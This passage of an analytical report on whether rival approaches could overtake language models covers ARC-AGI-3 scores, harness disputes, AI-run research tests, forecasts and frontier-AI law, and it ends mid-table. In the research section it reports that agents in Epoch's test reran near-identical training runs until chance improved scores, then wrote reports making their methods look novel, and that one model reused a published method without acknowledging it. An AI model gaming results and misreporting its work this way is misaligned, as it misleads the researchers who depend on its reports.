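| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

By then Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

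ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote compact notes, almost like algebra, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, these included a route finder, a model of the guards' patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. A language model had thus built a symbolic world model and a search program within a single game. In its most efficient setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

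The source of this ability is less clear. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games, and the foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the ARC puzzles' colour code without being given it. But ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI also found some evidence outside the test. Since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average been better than the median person at learning an unfamiliar board game.

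ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The result is still bad news for rivals whose main selling point was learning unfamiliar games. VERSES, which had described its own test games as directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3, had closed its research 11 weeks earlier.

### The dispute over the harness

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal support, because a harness written for particular games may contain its designer's insights. In one test, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

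OpenAI objected that the standard harness handicapped its models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

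Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings acceptable if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the test. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable if they report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter", which uses the memory features each company designed for its own models.

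The table gives Astra's scores and total costs (to the nearest $100) on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
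| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra did better and cost less at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the standard harness. More reasoning often reduced the total cost, probably because the model wasted fewer moves. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $18 for each game they completed.

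TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

The higher score better reflects what the approach can do, since customers also use these models with memory and tools. It also suggests that older models were more capable than their official scores indicated. Nvidia reports 50.2% for GPT-5.5 inside one of its agent systems, compared with an official 0.43%, though the two figures may come from different sets of games. Another Nvidia system raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%. In both cases engineers left the model unchanged and improved the software around it, which can take much less time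 than training a new model.

### What a very low score means

Mercury 3 Preview, a diffusion language model released in October 2026 by the American company Inception, scored 0.17%. A conventional language model writes one word or word fragment after another, whereas a diffusion model drafts a whole block of text and then revises many parts of it at once. The main advantage is speed. Inception says the previous version answered in 1.7 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Diffusion models also borrow from the leading approach. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model that uses the transformer, as conventional language models do.

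Conventional models with similar scores on the foundation's older puzzles also did poorly on the new games, so the result doesn't show that diffusion models in particular can't learn them.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview (diffusion) | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
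| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |

Differences near the bottom of the scale mean very little. A model that finishes the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as a person earns a fifteenth of that game's score, or 0.12% of the total across 55 games. Mercury's whole score is less than a model would earn from two easy levels, and a single lucky level could account for half the gap between Mercury and Muse Spark Open. ARC Prize's table also omits which harness each model used, which can affect scores a great deal, as Astra's results show.

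Small or inexpensive models are even weaker evidence of what an approach could do at full scale. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, and nobody would now take that as the limit of conventional language models. Inception has had far less money to test the limits of its own approach. *The Next Step for dLLMs*, by its chief executive, Ermon, announced a funding round of $50 million, about a twentieth of what AMI Labs or World Labs raised. A useful comparison would involve training diffusion and conventional models on the same data at several levels of compute, then giving them equivalent harnesses.

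### Language models as researchers

Rival approaches can also use agents built on the leading approach to write their software and run their experiments. This might help a lot when an approach has few specialists. Capsule networks, for instance, ran slowly partly because nobody had written fast GPU kernels for them. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system, TTT-Discover, that made a kernel used in AlphaFold more than 15% better than the best human versions. If agents can do this for unusual operations as well, they could remove one of the disadvantages that hold rival approaches back.

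Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which agents had to devise a better way to train a language model. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

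Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch accounted for the lost time. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their methods look new and effective. A small team working on a neglected approach would have to check such claims itself, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

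Two newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. So part of the difficulty was carrying out a research idea, even when the idea was probably in the model's training data.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published the same month, gives a more favourable picture of a narrower skill. It tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each of the eight research tasks had a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. For each task, the study compared how much computing time each model and the best of at least two human experts needed to reach the same result.

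Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. The stronger ones mostly combined published techniques, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that models are less inventive than people. A short task on one GPU probably leaves little room for invention.

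### Would this help favour the leader?

Neither test compared the same agent's work on a familiar approach with its work on an unfamiliar one. Epoch's test concerned language models, and TasteVal consists of mainstream text and image tasks. *ResearchGym* (2026) covers a wider range, including reinforcement learning and systems that learn continually. It gives agents the data and older methods from published papers but withholds each paper's new method. Researchers could extend this design to active inference or symbolic search to see whether agents do worse there.

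If agents mostly recombine published techniques, they will probably help the leading approach more, because it has more techniques to combine. A thousand techniques form about 500,000 pairs, while 50 form only 1,225. Most pairs will be useless, and researchers in a crowded field have already tried many of the obvious ones, so the leader's advantage is smaller than 400-fold. An agent can also read a rival approach's papers and code before it starts, although it will have seen far fewer examples of what tends to go wrong.

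Agents also depend on quick, clear feedback. In four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress from Claude Opus 5. Its efficiency relative to the experts, who had worked with both, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it matters for approaches that lack standard benchmarks.

Slow physical trials also limit how much agents can speed up a project. Suppose agents make all the work except experiments ten times faster. A language-model project that spends 20% of its time waiting for experiments would finish about 3.6 times as fast. A robotics project that spends 80% of its time waiting for trials would finish only about 1.2 times as fast.

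The leader's advantage should be smallest against world models and other neural networks, which share much of its code and many of its methods. The advantage also depends on who directs the agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Companies that earn their money from language models have an obvious reason to use most of their agents to improve those models. But a rival laboratory can rent similar agents, and at $282 an attempt it could try 30 ideas for less than the average cost of one attempt by a human expert in TasteVal.

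## Forecasts of when another approach might take the lead

Forecasters disagree about whether language models can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a change of approach and, if they can't, how sudden the change would be. Some company executives believe language models have already reached AGI. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus, three prominent critics of language models, think they lack something essential. The blogger Scott Alexander expects any new approach to continue from where language models stop, at about the same speed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a new approach to go from obscurity to far beyond human ability in two years or less.

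### Are language models enough?

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Both have products to sell, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

The society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. It scored lower on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs (72.6%), and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line (57.9%). Some of the proposed tests need a body, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

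The trend in scores is a better argument than any single score that language models will keep their lead. The best result on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 and shows no sign of slowing. Language models also went from almost nothing to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, even though the benchmark's unfamiliar games seemed to suit other approaches. Developers have kept adding what the models lacked, such as reinforcement learning, tools and memory. If they can keep doing this, another approach may never get far enough ahead on anything important to take the lead.

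But a steep trend doesn't show where progress will level off, and most of these tests cover work that a computer can easily check. In Hong's tests of everyday office work, even the leading models fell short.

### What the critics think is missing

LeCun expects the next breakthrough to come from world models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He thinks language models lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he pointed out that robots still can't do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. He concluded that there is "a huge gap to fill" between understanding language and understanding the real world (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He accepts that language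 models excel at coding and mathematics, which he considers unusually predictable.

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he also argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

Slow progress in robotics doesn't show that language models are the wrong approach, because scarce data and expensive trials would slow down a better method too. To support LeCun's explanation, a world model would have to outperform a robot controller built on a language model and trained on the same recordings.

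Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that language models learn to behave like people but have no goals, so they can't judge whether their own actions are good or bad. He also argued that high-quality human data is running out and that training on it can't produce new knowledge (金, *强化学习之父*, 2026).

The claim about new knowledge has held up poorly. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, generated by an internal model, for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Sutton could reply that the proof supports his approach, because leading language models now learn partly by trial and error. He already cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems this way, as evidence. Since both sides can cite the OpenAI proof, it does little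 to settle the argument.

Sutton's remaining objection is that a language model stops learning when its developer releases it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. His new company, Oak Lab, wants to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much as a small light bulb. Networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, a problem he calls "totally curable".

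*图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton cannot yet build OaK, his proposed design in which an agent sets itself smaller problems and learns a skill for solving each one. He thinks AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that he expects learning from experience to be as widely accepted in eight years as language models are today.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need symbolic methods. He called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra writes symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the system impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key question is how robust this ability is. He suspects that Astra will do best where a computer can check the answers, and will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

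Astra's success also means that Marcus could be right about symbolic methods and language models could still keep their lead. If language models can learn to write their own symbolic programs, they may gain the symbolic methods they lack.

Some researchers have already moved to the alternatives. Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who, in his eighth year of studying language models, began to feel he was hitting a dead end. Such moves help rival approaches, but they are weak evidence that language models are failing, because the press rarely covers researchers who stay. LeCun and Sutton, like Huang and Brockman, also have companies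 to promote.

### Would a new approach continue the trend?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) responds to people who say that AGI must be far off because it needs a new approach. He grants that it needs one and asks how much difference that would make to the timing.

Alexander first asks how new the approach would have to be. He lists as landmarks neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and treats them as a family tree. A successor might branch off at the transformer, as LeCun expects, or earlier, but Alexander thinks it will very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one.

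He then argues that the leading companies could adopt it quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. They have little reason to risk switching while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out ideas they already have, then progress resuming where it left off. Extrapolating from language models would then give roughly the right forecast even if language models never reached AGI.

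In speech recognition, most leading groups switched to deep networks within three years and kept much of their old system. Progress in both speech and image recognition became several times faster after the switch, so a forecast that assumes an unchanged rate could underestimate later progress.

This forecast could also be too fast, because companies may have no working replacement ready. Protein structure prediction stalled for about ten years before neural networks transformed it. That field had far fewer researchers and much less money than AI has now, so a stall today would probably be shorter, but a few months still looks optimistic. Computing power also won't help if the new approach lacks data, as in robotics, or runs badly on GPUs.

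### Could a rival jump ahead?

Byrnes described a much more abrupt scenario in 2025. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that another kind of AI, based on the principles of the human brain, will reach it, probably within 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a single learning method repeated across its surface. He thinks this method is simple enough for the human genome to specify, since we have only about 25,000 genes and most serve other purposes. People have used the cortex to learn farming, physics and computer programming with little biological change. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found.

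He also expects it to need about a thousandth of the computing power that the largest language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Ten Nvidia H200 chips, each running at the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier, would finish in about two months. They would cost about $400,000, which thousands of organisations could afford.

The jump comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but, in Byrnes's view, struggles to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes thinks almost every obstacle to superintelligence would also stop such a system from doing anything impressive. Once researchers had removed those obstacles, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work would remain. The system would also attract little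 attention before then, because to get noticed it would have to do something language models couldn't.

Another researcher replied to Byrnes that the approach would first appear in a weaker form. Early versions would be inefficient, so they would become useful on large clusters of chips well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers would also combine them with language models and human data to get results sooner. Each of these steps would produce something useful and visible.

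The same researcher used Go to estimate how much more computing power it takes to get from a skilled human's level to one far beyond any human. The researcher placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations (a measure of how much players' abilities vary) above the median and a strongly superhuman system 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. AlphaZero seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so crossing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, the researcher expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

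If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as it did for approach A in the first section's example, a 300-fold increase would take 2.3 years and a 40,000-fold increase would take 4.3 years. A company with large unused clusters could scale up faster, especially if the first version needed only ten chips.

Another exchange concerned evolution, which improves things in small steps. The brain must therefore contain many parts that were useful when they first appeared, so researchers copying it might also make steady progress. But they might copy the parts in a different order and make little progress until the end, just as someone rebuilding a modern steam engine piece by piece could find that nothing worked until the last piece was in place.

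The history of AI supports the reply to Byrnes, though not decisively. Neural networks had working precursors in all five fields they took over, and their biggest successes needed much more computing power than those precursors. AlphaFold made the largest jump, but its score rose in two steps, two years apart. But none of these systems came close to general intelligence, so their history doesn't rule out a sudden jump to it.

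People who think language models are a dead end do not necessarily expect AI to advance in a sudden jump. LeCun said in Seoul that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

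### What surveys of researchers found

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

This shows that doubts about language models extended well beyond a few famous critics, but someone who expected language models to succeed with better memory and more reinforcement learning could have answered the question the same way as someone who expected a completely different approach to succeed. The survey also predates GPT-5 and everything since, including the results that led Marcus to call Astra impressive.

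Researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and combined their answers into a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. In July 2026 Sutton cited a median estimate of 2040, adding that it could be 10 years too late or 20 years too early. These forecasts apply to any approach, so they don't directly show when another approach might take the lead.

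### A rule for the waiting time

Alexander offers a simple way to estimate when the next change will come, based on the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something non-perishable has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

Let a be the number of years since the last change of approach, and T the unknown number of years until the next. Nobody knows whether we are near the beginning or the end of the gap between these changes, so suppose we are equally likely to be at any point in it. Then the share of the gap that has passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

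The next change comes within t years if T is no greater than t. In that case a/(a + T) is at least a/(a + t), which has a probability of 1 − a/(a + t). Therefore

P(change within t years) = t/(t + a)

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives t = a, so the median wait is as long as the time since the last change. Setting it equal to 1/4 gives 4t = t + a, or t = a/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable change within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander also applies the rule to deep learning, which he dates to 16 years ago, and gets a 25% chance of a comparable change within about five years.

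He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a change this large should give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. That doesn't follow, because a new approach could be as important as the transformer and still not lead to AGI. If only half of such changes would lead to AGI, the chance falls to 12.5%.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a change. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this problem for the Lindy effect in general: "How do you define the thing?" The table applies the rule to five landmarks from Alexander's list, counting in whole years to 2026.

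| Last change | Years since | Chance of another within a year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 33% | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 | 20% | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 10% | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 6% | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 2% | 20 years | 59 years |

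Reasoning models kept the transformer and text prediction but added large-scale reinforcement learning. The formula gives a 25% chance of another change within eight months if this counts as a new approach, or within three years if it counts as an improvement to the old one. It can't determine which classification is right. The rows also describe changes of different sizes, so the short waits in the top rows are for developments much smaller than the invention of deep learning.

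Even with an agreed list, the rule can fail badly at particular moments. In 1968, a year after multi-layer networks, it would have given a 2% chance that the next landmark was at least 42 years away. The next landmark, deep learning, arrived 42 years later, in 2010. In 2009, the rule would have given only a 2% chance of a landmark within a year. It is least reliable just after a landmark and just before one, and nobody can know in advance that one is about to arrive.

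With a = 9, the formula also leaves a 25% chance that the next change is more than 27 years away and a 5% chance that it is more than 171 years away. Alexander regards the formula's estimates as an upper bound on the wait, since the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems are beginning to help them. But researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. In the TasteVal experiments, AI agents mostly recombined published techniques, so it is uncertain how much they would speed up the invention of a new approach.

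Another difficulty is that the rule measures the time between inventions, not the time until another approach takes the lead. Most of the neural-network methods that took the lead in the 2010s were based on ideas about 20 years old. World models and reinforcement learning already exist, so the next leading approach may need no new invention, only enough data or computing power to become competitive. The rule is too crude for precise forecasts, but it is still useful for checking claims that a change is impossible within five years or certain within two.

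### Signs that would separate the forecasts

Some future observations would fit one of these views much better than the others.

| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Robots built on language models do unfamiliar household chores without special training | Language models are enough |
| The best language models stop improving although companies keep adding compute | Something is missing |
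| A rival gains more from each increase in compute, and a leading company moves many of its chips to it | A new approach continues the trend |
| A system that cost under $1 million to train does valuable work that no language model can do | A rival jumps ahead |

Slow progress would show up on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's trend line stood at about 168 in early November 2026 and would reach about 182 a year later. If the best score in November 2027 were still 174, as it was when Claude Fable 5.2 came out, it would be eight points below the line. That would be a good reason to suspect a stall, but a shortage of chips or a delayed release could also cause one slow year.

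A rival approach's steeper scaling curve could provide the longest warning, because researchers can measure it while the rival is still behind. If the curves would cross at 1,000 times the rival's present budget, and that budget grew fourfold a year, the rival would catch up in five years. This works only where the two curves are comparable, and a video model's curve is not comparable with a chatbot's.

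A leading company moving chips to another approach is a more convincing sign that the approach might take the lead than a large investment in a start-up, because the company gives up computing power it could have used for paying customers or its next language model. But companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders might have to infer a change from hiring, new data collection or contracts for unusual hardware. By then, the company could be a year into the project.

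The jump Byrnes expects might come with almost no warning. He allows that a single training run could take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, so a year without signs of one is hardly evidence against him. He does make one testable claim, that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objected that almost no human can do this either. If a language model did it anyway, Byrnes would have to give up an important part of his argument, but repeated failures would do much less to support it.

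Hybrid systems will make the other signs harder to interpret. If a robot that combines a language model with a world model learns to clean any kitchen, LeCun's supporters and his opponents will both claim the success as evidence for their view. Researchers could test how much each component contributes by removing it and measuring how much performance falls, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer. Forecasters could also agree on tests beforehand, as Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have done with a list of ten very different tasks. According to AGI Society, they would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence.

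## Laws and safety methods written around language models

If another approach replaced language models, regulators and developers would start with laws and safety methods designed mainly for language models. Laws in the EU and three American states identify the most advanced AI largely by training compute, and the European Commission also considers the kind of output a model produces. A powerful system of another kind could meet neither criterion. Some methods developers use to check and train their models would also stop working, while others would need only new test material.

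### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI and AI models separately. Its rules on sensitive uses, such as hiring and medical devices, apply to almost any method, because the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. An explanatory recital includes systems that reason from symbolic knowledge. A company that screened job applicants with an active inference agent instead of a language model would have the same duties.

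The rules on models are narrower and cover general-purpose AI models, defined as those that show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines for recognising such models. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission first suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

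For an ordinary neural network, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text:

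6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is just under the threshold. Another example, a model that trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, comes to 6.5 × 10^23. This figure is the running time multiplied by the chip's maximum speed and by the share of that speed the program achieves, here about half. This second calculation works for any approach that runs on known hardware.

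Compute and type of output are only indicators. A model can meet both and still be exempt if it does one narrow job, or meet neither and qualify if it is general enough. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) mentions weather modelling as probably out of scope, and notes that "significant generality" remains undefined. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

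Strict duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An annex lists factors to consider, and some of them, such as how autonomous a model is and how well it learns new tasks, are relevant to any approach to AI.

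This power of designation is the Act's best protection against a rival to language models that needs little compute. But it applies only to general-purpose models, so there would first be a dispute about whether a new kind of system is "general". The Commission would also have to learn that the system exists and gather enough evidence to compare it with leading language models, which is difficult when the same tests don't work on both.

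That dispute might arise over LeCun's world models, which Chatellier describes as non-generative. Such a model would produce abstract summaries rather than language, images or video, so it would not meet the Commission's indicative test however much compute it used. If engineers connected it to a language model so that it could answer questions, the combined system would generate text and would probably meet the test.

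Developers who build on language models may also avoid being classed as providers. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a robotics company takes an open language model trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses another 10^23 FLOP to teach it to control a robot. That is a tenth of the original compute, so the company would not become a provider, even though the modified model can do things the original could not.

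### Frontier models in American law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law's main definition does not mention language. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same 10^26 figure (DLA Piper, 2025).

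New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul had objected to the original bill's broad duties and lack of specificity. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's almost word for word. These definitions take effect on 1 January 2027, as does an Illinois law with the same compute threshold, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

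The table compares how the definitions apply to five hypothetical developers that each use 2 × 10^26 FLOP on training, enough to pass every threshold. Its answers are interpretations of the legal texts, since no court has ruled on such cases.

| System | The EU's indicative test | State definition of a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Meets it | Meets it |
| World model that turns written descriptions into moving scenes | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
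| World model that predicts only abstract summaries | Does not meet it | Arguable, because its output may not be "general" |
| Agent that learns many skills only from its own experience | Does not meet it | Arguable, because it may have no "broad data set" |
| Weather model | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |

The fourth system resembles what David Silver and Richard Sutton want to build. A regulator could argue that a long record of varied experience is a broad data set, and the developer could reply that the agent started with no data. The state definitions still suit other approaches better than the EU's indicative test does, because they do not specify a type of output.

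Other parts of SB 53 show that its drafters were thinking mainly of chatbots. For example, a developer's transparency report must list the languages a model supports. One of the three kinds of catastrophe in the law is expert-level help with making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which a system without language could hardly give. An agent of any kind could cause the other two, which are cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user.

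A developer's duties depend on revenue as well as compute. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue, has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers face a less stringent requirement, a transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a company in Ineffable Intelligence's position, with $1.1 billion in funding and no established product, could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the main duty. New York used to define large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change favours small companies, as well as well-funded rivals that have not started selling anything.

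New York may go further with a proposed second version of the RAISE Act, which would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Such a limit would do little to restrain an approach to AI that needed few computing resources.

In Congress, the version of *The FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Trahan's office published in July 2026 copies the state definition, including the broad data set and the 10^26 operations. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that any later "substantial modification" counts towards the total. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer ones. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act,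 a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs developers use to build frontier models.

A limit on the growth of capabilities could in principle apply to any approach, however much compute it uses, but which systems the three bills cover will depend on how their final texts define a frontier or advanced model. An earlier federal bill shows how hard it might be to correct a bad definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations and allowed the Secretary of Energy to propose a new one, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

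### How far AXIOM falls below the thresholds

*AXIOM* gives enough detail to calculate an upper limit on the compute that this active inference system used to learn a game. Each step took up to 18 milliseconds to update the model and up to 534 to plan, a total of 552, on one Nvidia A100. That chip's maximum speed for the matrix calculations common in AI is about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. For 10,000 steps, the limit is

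10,000 × 0.552 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP

The true figure is certainly lower, because no program keeps a chip at its maximum speed throughout.

| Threshold | Size (FLOP) | Multiple of AXIOM's maximum |
|---|---|---|
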